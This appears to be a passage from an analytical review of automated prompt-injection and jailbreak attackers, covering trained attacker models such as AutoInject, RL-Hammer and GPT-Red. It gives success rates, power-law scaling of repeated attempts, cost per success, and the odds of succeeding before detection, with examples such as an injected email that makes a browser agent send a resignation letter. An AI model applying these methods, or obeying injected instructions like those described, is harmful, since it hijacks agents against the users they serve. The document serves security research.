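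AutoInject starts a new training run for each pairing of a user's task with an attacker's goal, and stops when it achieves both or has used 260 queries. In the main experiments, it therefore still searches for one attack at a time, even though it updates the attacker's weights during the search. Using all 260 queries takes about an hour and a half on a single Titan RTX, a desktop graphics card, and most of that time is spent waiting for the target to reply.

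The main test used the 949 pairings in the newer AgentDojo, but the researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on only 144 banking pairings to save money. The table shows the share of pairings in which an attack succeeded. "Random changes" is a search with the same reward and number of queries that replaces 30% of the best text's tokens at random in each step.

| Target | Best fixed template | Random changes | AutoInject |
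|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.9% | 45.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0% | 34.0% | 39.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking) | 5.7% | 7.6% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 4.8% | 11.5% |

The comparison with templates is unfair because a template gets one attempt and AutoInject gets up to 260. AutoInject also builds on a template, since the attacker model only writes a short suffix that follows a hand-written message. Random changes are a fairer baseline, and the trained policy beats them by 24 percentage points on Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 3 to 7 points on the other targets.

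Chen and colleagues also tested the method on the banking pairings with parts removed. Against GPT-4.1-nano, the full version broke 97.7% of the pairings, but the same 1.5-billion-parameter model broke 90.5% with no weight updates and no comparisons, just by making many attempts. Against GPT-5-nano, the full version broke 36.6%, compared with 25.0% using only weight updates, 19.4% using only comparisons, and 17.4% using neither. So training matters most when the target is hard, and there it roughly doubles the success rate.

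GPT-5-nano completed 80.4% of users' tasks when nobody attacked it and 90.2% under AutoInject's attacks. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to the reward for preserving the user's task, but it is probably a product of how they measured completion. They count a task as completed if any attack achieves both the attacker's goal and the user's task, or if no attack works and the agent completes the task, so repeated attempts give the agent many chances. The figure was even higher, at 94.0%, under random changes, which involve no training.

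AutoInject's advantage over other searches is less clear. With Qwen3-4B as the target, it broke 42.5% of the 80 pairings that Hofer and colleagues used, while an evolutionary search modelled on the one by Nasr and colleagues broke 40.0%. Chen and colleagues give TAP 36.6%, a figure from Hofer's 2025 thesis, but the later paper by Hofer and colleagues puts tailored TAP at 44.6%. With only 80 pairings, these differences are weak evidence that any of the methods is better. On banking tasks with GPT-5-nano, the gap between AutoInject and evolutionary search was larger, at 36.6% to 13.9%. However, Chen and colleagues had to write the evolutionary search themselves, and gave it a much smaller model and fewer queries than the original had.

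On Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger version of the model that Yin and colleagues attacked, AutoInject succeeded on 7 of 32 difficult pairings, while the best template succeeded on one. AgentDojo's test procedure didn't always work with newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, consistently asked for clarification before acting, which the procedure doesn't allow for.

### Trained attackers specialise

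An attacker trained on one target may be useless against another. RL-Hammer's attacker for GPT-4o succeeded 98% of the time on that model and 56% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which it had not been trained on. It succeeded only 1% of the time on GPT-5 and never on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attacks can fail to transfer even between models from the same family. The attacker for GPT-5-mini succeeded 92% of the time on that model but never on GPT-5. Wen and colleagues reached 72% on GPT-5 by training an attacker on both models.

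These rates come from InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark than AgentDojo, in which the agent has only the tool the user's task needs and the tool the attacker wants it to use. Wen and colleagues claim at least 80% success on every target, but their own results include 72% on GPT-5 and 77% on Claude Sonnet 4. On AgentDojo, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even when the user openly requested the attacker's tasks, the two models completed them only 63% and 40% of the time, respectively, so RL-Hammer achieved a large part of what was possible.

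Suffixes produced by AutoInject sometimes work on other tasks and models. Chen and colleagues optimised suffixes for five banking pairings on GPT-5-nano and reused them unchanged on eight pairings from all four applications. The suffixes succeeded 55.8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 48.3% on GPT-4o-mini, but only 10.0% on GPT-5-nano itself. An RL-Hammer attacker trained on 114 banking tasks succeeded 0% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 25% on each of the other two models.

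A second test paired one attacker's goal with all 16 banking tasks. AutoInject's suffixes succeeded 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini but only 1.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, down from 55.8% in the first test. The drop on Gemini suggests that these transfer rates depend heavily on which few tasks the researchers chose.

The attack texts also show specialisation. RL-Hammer tends to use one pattern for every goal, though the pattern may differ between training runs. When Wen and colleagues added a reward for diversity, the attacker earned it by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant questions while keeping the same basic attack. In the examples printed in *Heads of Security* (2026), an RL-Hammer attacker trained against one defence writes long, repetitive messages, while another trained against a different defence writes short ones.

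As a result, people who test defences with RL-Hammer generally train a new attacker for each target. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this with a Llama attacker and five A100 GPUs.

### Does a strong attacker have to be large?

The attackers in these experiments had 1.5, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and some beat leading commercial models of their time. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had already used attackers the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. An attacker doesn't need to match its target in general ability if it can practise on that target.

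RL-Hammer's training, however, took 99,200 attempts, from 40 rounds of eight attempts at each of 310 goals. Wen and colleagues warn that a provider might notice such traffic and ban the account. Once training is over, the attacker model may not be needed, because some of RL-Hammer's attacks consist of fixed sentences placed before and after the goal, which anyone could reuse by hand.

The small attackers also had help from larger models and from people. AutoInject uses GPT-4o-mini for its comparisons and a human-written template for most of the message. Its attacker model is also given example suffixes that Claude wrote. One nonsense suffix from training worked in 70 of the 949 pairings on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Chen and colleagues suspect it came from those examples.

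The weaker results against GPT-5-nano are partly due to training data. When Yin and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter attacker on AgentDojo's office workspace, it succeeded on 24% of single attempts against GPT-5-nano across the whole benchmark. Adding tasks from AgentDyn to the training raised this to 52% with an attacker of the same size.

So a model does not have to be large to produce strong attacks. None of these three projects tested whether a larger model would do better with the same training, but Chen, Yin and their colleagues expect that it would.

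### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes an attacker that OpenAI built from its frontier models and trained by reinforcement learning to find prompt injections against the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser. In agent mode, the model reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf.

The attacker can test an injection before submitting it. While it reasons, it can send a candidate to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if it had come across that text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. This record gives the attacker far more information than a pass or a fail. The attacker revises the text and reruns the simulation several times before submitting a final version. Training then adjusts the attacker's weights according to its successes and failures, so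 it learns across attempts as well as searching within each one.

Outsiders don't get that record, because OpenAI hides the agent's reasoning from users. The company treats this as a deliberate advantage that should help it find attacks first. The attacker's success therefore wouldn't show that an outsider with the same model could do as well.

In OpenAI's published example, the attacker places an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email during the task and follows its instructions. It sends the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name and never writes the out-of-office reply. OpenAI reports that the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it used strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

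OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model on attacks of this kind and gave it to all Atlas users. It also used the records of successful attacks to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context and other safeguards around the model. The results are hard to judge because the post doesn't give success rates from before or after the update, the attacker's size, the computing power used or the number of attacks found. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

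### Training attacker and defenders together

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) provides some of the missing figures for a later attacker. This attacker is trained by self-play, learning at the same time as a varied group of defender models. Training rewards the attacker for successful injections, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working, so the attacker has to find new ones. This discourages it from settling on one pattern, as RL-Hammer did. Self-play may also ease the problem of constant failure if some defenders are weak enough to beat early on, though OpenAI doesn't make that argument.

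OpenAI used about as much computing power for GPT-Red as for some of its largest post-training runs. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) write in *GPT-Red* that the system is meant to both test and strengthen OpenAI's production models. OpenAI used the system's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wen, who led the work on RL-Hammer, is a co-author of the paper.

To test whether GPT-Red could handle unfamiliar situations, OpenAI recreated a public prompt injection competition with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. Nasr and colleagues found the opposite in their 2025 competition, where people beat the automated search. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the number of attempts each side had, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

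OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red received a description of the machine and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see which tools the agent called. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

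OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, a general model prompted to act as an attacker. The test had ten scenarios, in which the goal was to make a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini leak data. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them and used fewer tokens. This is some evidence that training on attacks adds something that a capable general model lacks, but the test was small and OpenAI hasn't said how large GPT-Red is.

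## How much do more attempts help, and what does a success cost?

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Red with human red-teamers leaves out attempt counts. These matter because a small chance of success on each attempt can add up to a large chance over many attempts. How much repetition helps depends on how much the chance per attempt varies between tasks.

### Two targets with the same success rate

Suppose every attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and

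$$P(\text{success within } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

At $p$ = 2%, the attacker succeeds 2% of the time with one attempt, 18% with 10 and 87% with 100.

Now suppose the lighthouse attack always works on 2% of the email assistant's tasks and never on the rest. A test with one attempt per task would again give a success rate of 2%, but so would a test with 100 attempts per task. We can't distinguish these two targets by their single-attempt success rates.

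Real targets fall somewhere in between. If task $i$ has its own success rate $p_i$, the share of tasks broken within $k$ attempts is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^k$. Putting a published average rate into the formula instead gives an equal or higher value, so it tends to overestimate how much repeated attempts help.

### Why Best-of-N follows a power law

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to pure repetition. A program makes random changes to the lettering of a forbidden request and sends it, then tries again with new changes until a reply counts as a success or it has used N attempts. It doesn't use the results of failed attempts to choose the next changes. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, it succeeded on 41% of 159 requests within 100 attempts, 63% within 1,000 and 78% within 10,000.

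They found that success rates on many models roughly followed a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

ASR is the share of requests broken within N attempts, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. For the three Sonnet figures, the left side is 0.89, 0.47 and 0.25, so it roughly halved with each tenfold increase in attempts. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted ASR at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text, but their predictions were consistently too low for the models that ended up most vulnerable.

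This is odd at first sight. For any single request the chance of repeated failure is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces the slower fall to differences between requests. Suppose that some requests are very hard, and that the density of success rates near zero is about $Cp^{b-1}$, where $C$ is a constant. The share of requests still unbroken after $k$ attempts is then

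$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\, C p^{b-1}\, dp \;\approx\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma(b)$ is just a number that depends on $b$. Less formally, after $k$ attempts the program has broken nearly every request whose rate is well above $1/k$ and almost none whose rate is well below it. The requests left over are roughly those with a rate below $1/k$, and their share shrinks as $k^{-b}$. Once most requests have broken, $-\log(\text{ASR})$ is almost equal to that share, which gives the law that Hughes and colleagues fitted.

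Frontier models' results on 159 requests had this kind of tail of hard cases. Llama 3 8B had no such tail, and its success rate didn't follow a power law. So the curve mostly reflects the mix of easy and hard requests in the test set. The target with a 2% weakness has an extreme mix, in which every hard task has a success rate of exactly zero.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law even for Best-of-N. Another team had reported that success eventually improves faster than the power law predicts, and the paper argues that this could be an effect of small test sets. That is plausible, because a set of 159 requests has a hardest one, and if each attempt at it has some chance of succeeding, the overall failure rate will fall exponentially again after enough attempts. Extrapolating far beyond the number of attempts tested is therefore risky.

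The calculation also assumes that each attempt is a new chance. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that this requires variation in the attack text or randomness in the target or its defence. Without either, a thousand attempts give the same result as one, so the paper recommends counting the distinct responses as a check. In the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, randomly altered requests succeeded in 24% of cases on Gemini 1.5 Pro within 500 attempts, 3.5 times as many as resending the original wording. Many of the successful texts were lucky, though, and worked only about 30% of the time when the researchers sent them again.

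### What the attacker learns from failures

Best-of-N does not use its failed attempts to write new ones. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains by doing so. In each of 21 scenarios, the target model has a job, such as drafting replies to support tickets, and the attacker model controls part of the text the target reads. After a failure, the attacker receives the target's reply and the checker's feedback and writes a new text. The target starts each round with no memory of the last. Three models attacked each other and themselves, five times per scenario, for up to 15 rounds. The table shows the share of these contests that the attacker had won by each round.

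| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 as target | GPT-5.4 as target | Gemini 2.5 Pro as target | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

In the abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, Jain and colleagues give slightly higher rates for 15 rounds, from 8.3 to 19.0%.

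If each round had had the same chance of success as the first, attackers would have won at most 4.7% of contests within 15 rounds. That estimate is shaky because it rests on three first-round successes in 945 contests. A control experiment on three scenarios gives better evidence. An attacker model that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. Without that history, it failed on all 540 attempts, 15 in each of 36 contests. On these tasks, then, nearly all the benefit of more attempts came from feedback.

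The size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks, because Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios during development so that attacks could succeed over several rounds, which favours an attacker that learns. Two of the 13 wins are also questionable as security failures, since they came from a code reviewer approving code that the attacker had already repaired, and the result without them is 11 to 0.

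### Four attempts at 5% cannot make 30%

Hofer and colleagues report that their universal tree search had an overall success rate of 4.7% against GPT-5 and broke 30% of pairings within four attempts. These figures cannot be based on the same kind of attempt, because four attempts at a 4.7% success rate would break at most 18.8% of pairings, even if no two successes fell on the same pairing.

The 4.7% is an average over 1,920 trials, six for each of four searches on each of 80 pairings. The 30% is the share of pairings broken at least once in four searches, so an "attempt" here is a whole search followed by six trials. The definition doesn't specify how many of the six must succeed, but presumably one is enough, which would give each pairing 24 chances.

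If each of the 24 trials had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the attacker would break about 69% of pairings. It actually broke 30%, which shows that the successes were unevenly distributed. About 90 trials succeeded across the 24 pairings it broke, an average of roughly four in 24 trials per pairing. On the 11 or so pairings that the tailored texts broke, the average was nearly eight in 24.

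The other 56 pairings may also be vulnerable to the universal attack. A pairing with a true success rate of 2% would show no successes in 24 independent trials 62% of the time. The 4.7% figure applies to an attacker who can plant only one email, while the 30% figure applies to one who can keep trying different texts on the same task.

### The price of one success

If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average for one success. Building the search or training an attacker model adds a fixed cost $F$, which the attacker can spread over all $S$ successes:

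$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{c}{p} + \frac{F}{S}$$

If each attempt costs \$0.05 and 2% of attempts succeed, a success costs \$2.50 on average, excluding fixed costs. If the price per attempt halves and the success rate rises to 10%, a success costs \$0.25. The higher success rate accounts for a factor of five in that tenfold drop, and the lower price for a factor of two.

When an assistant is vulnerable on only some tasks, retrying the same task raises the cost of a success. Suppose an attacker doesn't know which tasks are vulnerable for the assistant that always fails on 2% of tasks and never on the rest. With one attempt per task, a success still costs \$2.50. With up to 10 attempts per task it costs \$24.55, and with up to 100 it costs \$245.05, because nearly all the money is spent on tasks where no attack will succeed. The attacker would do better to move on to a new task after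 each failure.

The results of Damianakis and Psounis's test of AutoPI on Claude Haiku 5.5 are very similar. The fixed opening attack needed about 24 attempts for each scenario it broke. The rest of the search added only two successes, at about 24,000 attempts each if it used its full allowance on every scenario it failed to break. The increase was smaller for Best-of-N on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where each extra success between 100 and 1,000 attempts took about 17 times as many attempts as one in the first hundred. This follows the method of Hughes and colleagues, which counts every attempt on every request, even after a success.

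Improving the attack text can help more than making more attempts. When Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with another known jailbreak method, the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on the same model fell from about 6,000 to 274.

Fixed costs, such as training queries, matter most to an attacker with few targets. In the comparison by Yin and colleagues, the trained attacker used about 11 queries per success over the 1,700 test cases, counting the 15,000 used for training, compared with about 275 for PAIR and 436 for TAP. With only 10 cases, the trained attacker would have needed more than 1,700 queries per success. Training becomes cheaper than PAIR at about 63 cases, assuming all queries cost the same.

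Universal attacks likewise spread their search time over many pairings. At the average running times Hofer and colleagues report, four universal searches take under 10 hours in total, or about 24 minutes for each GPT-5 pairing broken. Tailoring four searches to each of the 80 pairings takes 192 hours, or about 17 hours per pairing broken. The running times are averages for the method as a whole, so searches against GPT-5 alone may have taken longer.

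### What recent searches used

Few papers report how much computing a successful attack takes, but some give enough data to calculate it. The table combines the processor time and success rates that Damianakis and Psounis report for attacks on Qwen3.6-35B in AgentDojo. PIMiner builds a library of attack strategies before the test, and AutoDojo uses a language model to improve injections during the attack. The figures include training time.

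| Search | Scenarios broken | GPU-hours | GPU-minutes per scenario broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, one sweep of the catalogue | 230 of 949 | 29 | 8 |
| AutoPI, sweep and rewrites | about 407 of 949 | 96 | 14 |
| AutoDojo | about 242 of 389 | 51 | 13 |
| Climbing the Hill | about 829 of 949 | at least 141 | at least 10 |
| PIMiner | about 621 of 949 | over 220 | over 21 |

At an assumed rental price of \$3 per GPU-hour, these come to between \$0.40 and a little over \$1 per scenario. Differences between the searches make the ranking less meaningful. AutoDojo skipped the office workspace, the hardest application. The cheapest search also broke the smallest share of its scenarios, and easy scenarios are always cheap to break. Climbing the Hill made exactly 100 target calls per scenario on average, which suggests that it kept attacking after it had succeeded. Training took an estimated 78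 of its GPU-hours, and an attacker who reuses the trained model would not have to repeat it.

Attacks on frontier models use more model calls and tokens. The main experiment by Jain and colleagues took 13,189 rounds to produce 108 successes, or about 122 rounds and 244 model calls per success. They didn't record what they paid, but they estimate that they sent the models about 110 million tokens of text, or roughly a million per success. At an assumed \$5 per million tokens, a success would cost about \$5. Feedback raises the cost because the attacker model has to process a growing history before each new attempt.

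They also report that pooling three attacker models found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful texts as the best single attacker, but used three times the budget. No two successes used the same text, so the pooled count is the sum of the three attackers' counts. Running the best attacker three times would probably have found more with the same total budget.

Falling token prices reduce the cost of an attempt only if the attempt doesn't grow. A Best-of-N attempt is one short request, one reply and a judgement. An attempt on an agent can involve several model calls and pages of tool output, and PIMiner's attacker model alone writes about 10,000 tokens per attempt. In 2026, Damianakis and Psounis, a university team, used a cheap open model as the attacker but still didn't test the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because hundreds of attempts per scenario by four attackers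 would have exceeded their budget.

None of these papers tracks the cost of a success over several years. Under the formula, successes can become more expensive even as tokens get cheaper. If the price of an attempt falls from \$0.05 to \$0.025 while the success rate on the newest model falls from 2% to 0.2%, the cost per success rises from \$2.50 to \$12.50. The cost against the old model halves to \$1.25, because the success rate there is still 2%.

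### Practising in private

All of these costs leave out any consequence of failure other than the money spent. An attacker who runs an open model on their own hardware faces no other consequence. If the attacker instead builds a copy of the victim's application around the same hosted model, the victim sees nothing, but the provider can see the queries and may ban the account. Damianakis and Psounis note that every failed attempt on the victim's live service is a chance to be caught.

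Suppose each failure on the live service has a probability $d$ of being the one that gets the attacker caught and shut out. The chance of succeeding first is then

$$P(\text{success before detection}) = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}$$

With $p$ = 2% and $d$ = 10%, this is only 17%, however many attempts the attacker is prepared to make. Practising on a copy helps because it raises $p$ before the first live attempt.

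Jain and colleagues took 62 sequences of texts that had ended in success and sent them again, unchanged. Against the same model, the sequences succeeded 67% of the time. At that rate, an attacker with a 10% risk of detection per failure would succeed before being detected about 95% of the time. This estimate is somewhat too high, since a replay could use the whole sequence, including the texts that had failed before. Against a different model, the sequences succeeded only 12% of the time, so knowing which model the victim uses helps an attacker a great deal. Success also varied widely depending on which two models were involved. Sequences found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 replays, while those found on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

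A live service may also remember earlier attempts. In a separate test on three scenarios, the attacker won 57% of contests when the target started fresh each round and 31% when the target kept the conversation history. With instructions written for a continuing conversation, the attacker won only 15%.

On the live service, the sender of a planted email usually sees no reply. This puts the sender in the same position as the attacker model without history, which never won a contest.

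## Do more capable models write better attacks?

A more capable attacker model should waste fewer attempts. One attacker's success rate can't show whether it does, because the rate depends so much on the target. Panfilov and colleagues therefore tested many attackers against many targets in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025, revised in 2026 for the machine learning conference ICLR).

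### Six hundred pairs

The researchers paired attacker models with target models in more than 600 combinations, covering a wide range of developers, sizes and abilities. The attackers used four jailbreak methods in which a model writes ordinary sentences, as in PAIR and TAP, with up to 25 attempts. The researchers first removed the attackers' refusals, because otherwise a capable model that declined to help would have looked like a poor attacker.

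The paper measures capability with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Attack success rose almost linearly with the attacker's score. The paper gives the correlation as above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another, both strong. Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

The capability gap combines these two trends in one number. If $q_A$ and $q_T$ are the MMLU-Pro scores of the attacker and the target, then

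$$\text{gap} = \text{logit}(q_A) - \text{logit}(q_T), \qquad \text{logit}(q) = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so it is 0 for a score of 50%, about 1 for 73% and about −1 for 27%. A rise from 90% to 95% counts nearly four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%, which is sensible because the first rise halves the number of wrong answers.

The median fit is

$$\text{logit}(\text{success}) = 1.73 \times \text{gap} - 0.79$$

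With a gap of +1, the right-hand side is 0.94, so the odds of success are $e^{0.94}$, or about 2.56 to 1, a success rate of 72%. The table gives this case and two others for a target that scores 50%.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 50% | +1 | 72% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 31% |
| 27% | 50% | −1 | 7% |

Each one-unit increase in the gap multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6. An attacker needs a gap of about 0.46 to succeed on half of the requests, such as 61% for the attacker against 50% for the target. The predicted success rates are for up to 25 attempts, so the 31% at equal capability is much higher than the chance of success on a single attempt.

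This S-shaped curve is compatible with an almost linear trend because its middle is nearly straight. Against a target that scores 50%, the formula gives success rates of 18, 31, 48 and 66% for attackers that score 40, 50, 60 and 70%, respectively.

### When both sides improve

The formula depends only on the difference between the two logits. If the attacker and the target both rise from 50% to 73% on MMLU-Pro, the difference is still zero and the predicted success rate is still 31%. The new attacker does write better attacks, and its predicted success rate against the old target is 72%.

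The predicted success rate stays the same only if the attacker's and target's scores improve by the same amount in logits. Suppose an attacker that scores 80% faces a target that scores 60%. The gap between their scores is 0.98 logits, and the predicted success rate is 71%. If both gain ten percentage points, the gap grows to 1.35 and the predicted success rate rises to 82%. If both instead halve their wrong answers, reaching 90% and 80%, the gap shrinks to 0.81 and the predicted success rate falls to 65%.

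Often only the attacker or the target improves. If a company leaves an old model in its email assistant, each new generation of attacker models will do better against it. When people write attacks by hand, the target models improve while the attackers' skill changes slowly. Panfilov and colleagues warn that hand-written attacks may stop being a useful test once models are more capable than the people testing them.

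### How far to trust the curve

The evidence about attackers is stronger than the evidence about targets. Once attackers' refusals are removed, differences in their success against the same targets probably reflect ability. But more capable targets also tend to be newer, and their developers have usually done more to train them against jailbreaks, so we can't tell from the capability gap whether capability or training makes them harder to attack. Four early Llama models don't fit the curve, and older results also suggest that training can matter more than capability. PAIR, for example, did far better against GPT-4 than against the weaker but heavily trained Llama-2.

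MMLU-Pro is also only a proxy for skill at attacking. Success correlated with high scores on its social science questions, and Panfilov and colleagues argue from this that developers should measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are. Persuasive skill plausibly matters, since these jailbreaks work by persuading the target, but models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the others, so the correlation may not be specific to social science. If future models improve mainly at mathematics and programming, their overall scores could rise faster than their skill at attacking.

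Small errors in the scores matter more near the top of the scale. A one-point change in a score shifts the gap by 0.04 at 50%, but by 0.12 at 90%. If two equally capable models score 90%, overstating the attacker's score by one point raises the predicted success rate from 31% to 36%. The formula is therefore unreliable for predicting attacks between the best models, whose scores are close together.

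The curve describes models that are told to attack but have not been trained to do so. It can fail for models trained on attacks. For example, a measure of general knowledge would not have predicted that RL-Hammer's small attacker would succeed against GPT-5.

### What a better judge adds

A more capable model could also serve as the judge. Panfilov and colleagues found that better judges select better attacks but don't improve the attacks that the attacker model generates.

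Suppose the attacker model writes 25 lighthouse messages, of which five would work, and the attacker can send only one real email. A message picked at random works 20% of the time, and a perfect judge would raise that to 100%. If none of the 25 would work, even a perfect judge can't help. A better judge therefore helps most when the attacker can practise freely but has few chances on the live system, and it doesn't help an attacker who can send all 25.

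Hofer and colleagues are more optimistic about judges, and expect that a better-calibrated one could make tree search substantially more effective by focusing it on promising candidates. They may be right, because tree search revises the candidates it selects, so better selection in one round could lead to better-written attacks in the next. Their own judge also had plenty of room for improvement, since most of the successes it reported against GPT-5 were false. However, they did not test a better judge, and the jailbreak results are a reason to expect a smaller gain.

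### Injections written by two sizes of model

The evidence that capability also helps with injections comes mainly from Hofer and colleagues, who ran the TAP search with GPT-5 and with the smaller GPT-5-mini, changing only the attacker model. The table shows attack success rates over all trials. The last column, calculated from these rates, shows how much the stronger attacker raised the odds of success.

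| Kind of attack | Target | GPT-5-mini as attacker | GPT-5 as attacker | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to one pairing | Qwen3-4B | 36.6% | 44.6% | 1.4 |
| Tailored to one pairing | GPT-5 | 2.8% | 4.5% | 1.6 |
| Universal | Qwen3-4B | 10.7% | 45.2% | 6.9 |
| Universal | GPT-5 | 0.4% | 4.7% | 12 |

The stronger model did better in all four rows. Under the jailbreak formula, changing the attacker should multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every target. This is roughly true within each kind of attack, given that the 0.4% is only about eight successes in 1,920 trials, but it is far from true between the two kinds. At a slope of 1.73, the tailored attacks imply that GPT-5 is 0.2 to 0.3 units of capability ahead of GPT-5-mini, while the universal attacks imply a lead of 1.1 to 1.4. Both estimates compare the same two models, so the value of a better attacker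 must depend heavily on the kind of attack it has to write.

Hofer and colleagues explain that a universal attack is harder to write because one text has to work across many tasks. The weaker model ended up with texts that worked on particular tasks and failed on others. If they are right, capability helps most with the attacks that are easiest to reuse.

However, each universal figure comes from only four searches. If three of GPT-5's four searches had produced nothing, its 45.2% on Qwen3-4B could have fallen to about 11%, roughly the figure for GPT-5-mini. It is believable that more capable models write better attacks, but how much better is uncertain.

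The idea that weaker targets are easier to break is also less certain for injections, because a weak agent may be unable to carry out the attacker's task. Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google, resisted attacks better than Qwen3-4B but was worse at its users' tasks. Hofer and colleagues suspect that some of its resistance came from a lack of ability. They also cite a large public competition in which capability and robustness were only weakly correlated across model families.

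### Attackers that refuse

A model that can write an injection may still refuse to. Hofer and colleagues saw this happen in three ways. In the first, the attacker model refused outright and ignored the required output format, so the program had no candidate to test and the search stalled. In the second, it kept to the format but put a refusal where the attack should have been. In the third, which they call a self-disclosing injection, the model wrote a complete injection but also warned the target that the message was malicious and its instructions shouldn't be trusted.

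With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, about 47% of searches initially ended in an empty result (37%) or an explicit refusal (10%). After the researchers changed the attacker's instructions and the scoring, the total fell to about 23%, with 2% empty results and 21% explicit refusals. Part of the drop in empty results came from the model now refusing in the correct format. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-5-mini, which the researchers attribute to GPT-5's greater ability to follow complex instructions.

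This complicates the comparison of the two attackers, because GPT-5 was both more capable and less likely to refuse. If 23% of GPT-5-mini's tailored searches had produced nothing and the rest had worked as well as GPT-5's, its success rate on Qwen3-4B would have been about 34%, slightly below its actual 36.6%. Refusals alone could therefore explain the whole difference between the two models in that row of the table. The jailbreak study avoided this problem by removing refusals in advance, but nobody has yet run an equally large comparison for injections.

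### Reasoning models as attackers

Reasoning models work through a problem in a private draft before they answer, which should help with planning an attack. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, *Nature Communications*, 2026) tested four of them as attackers. They received written instructions, then held ten-turn conversations with each of nine target models on their own. Unlike the target in PAIR, these targets saw the whole conversation, so the attacker could start with innocent messages and escalate. The test covered 70 harmful requests. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5, giving 5 only to detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

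| Attacker | Requests that drew a top score from at least one target | Average score of all replies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0% | 1.85 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.1% | 2.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% | 1.70 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.9% | 0.55 |

The paper's headline success rate of 97.14% is the share of requests (68 of 70) that drew a top score in at least one of 36 conversations, one for each combination of attacker and target. If each conversation had an independent 9.4% chance of success, the rate would also be about 97%. Even for cybercrime, the category with the most top scores, only 7.89% of the targets' replies received one.

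Results also varied greatly between targets. At least one of the four attackers got a top score on 90% of requests against DeepSeek-V3, 61% against GPT-4o, and 2.86% (two requests out of 70) against Claude 4 Sonnet.

To test whether reasoning mattered, Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before it answers. On ten randomly chosen requests, only four of 900 replies got the top score, and the average was 0.885. They conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for high success rates. The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 supports this fairly well, because DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3. But reasoning evidently isn't enough by itself, because Qwen3 235B is also a reasoning model and averaged lower than V3. It often revealed its tactics to the target, and sometimes it confused the roles and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

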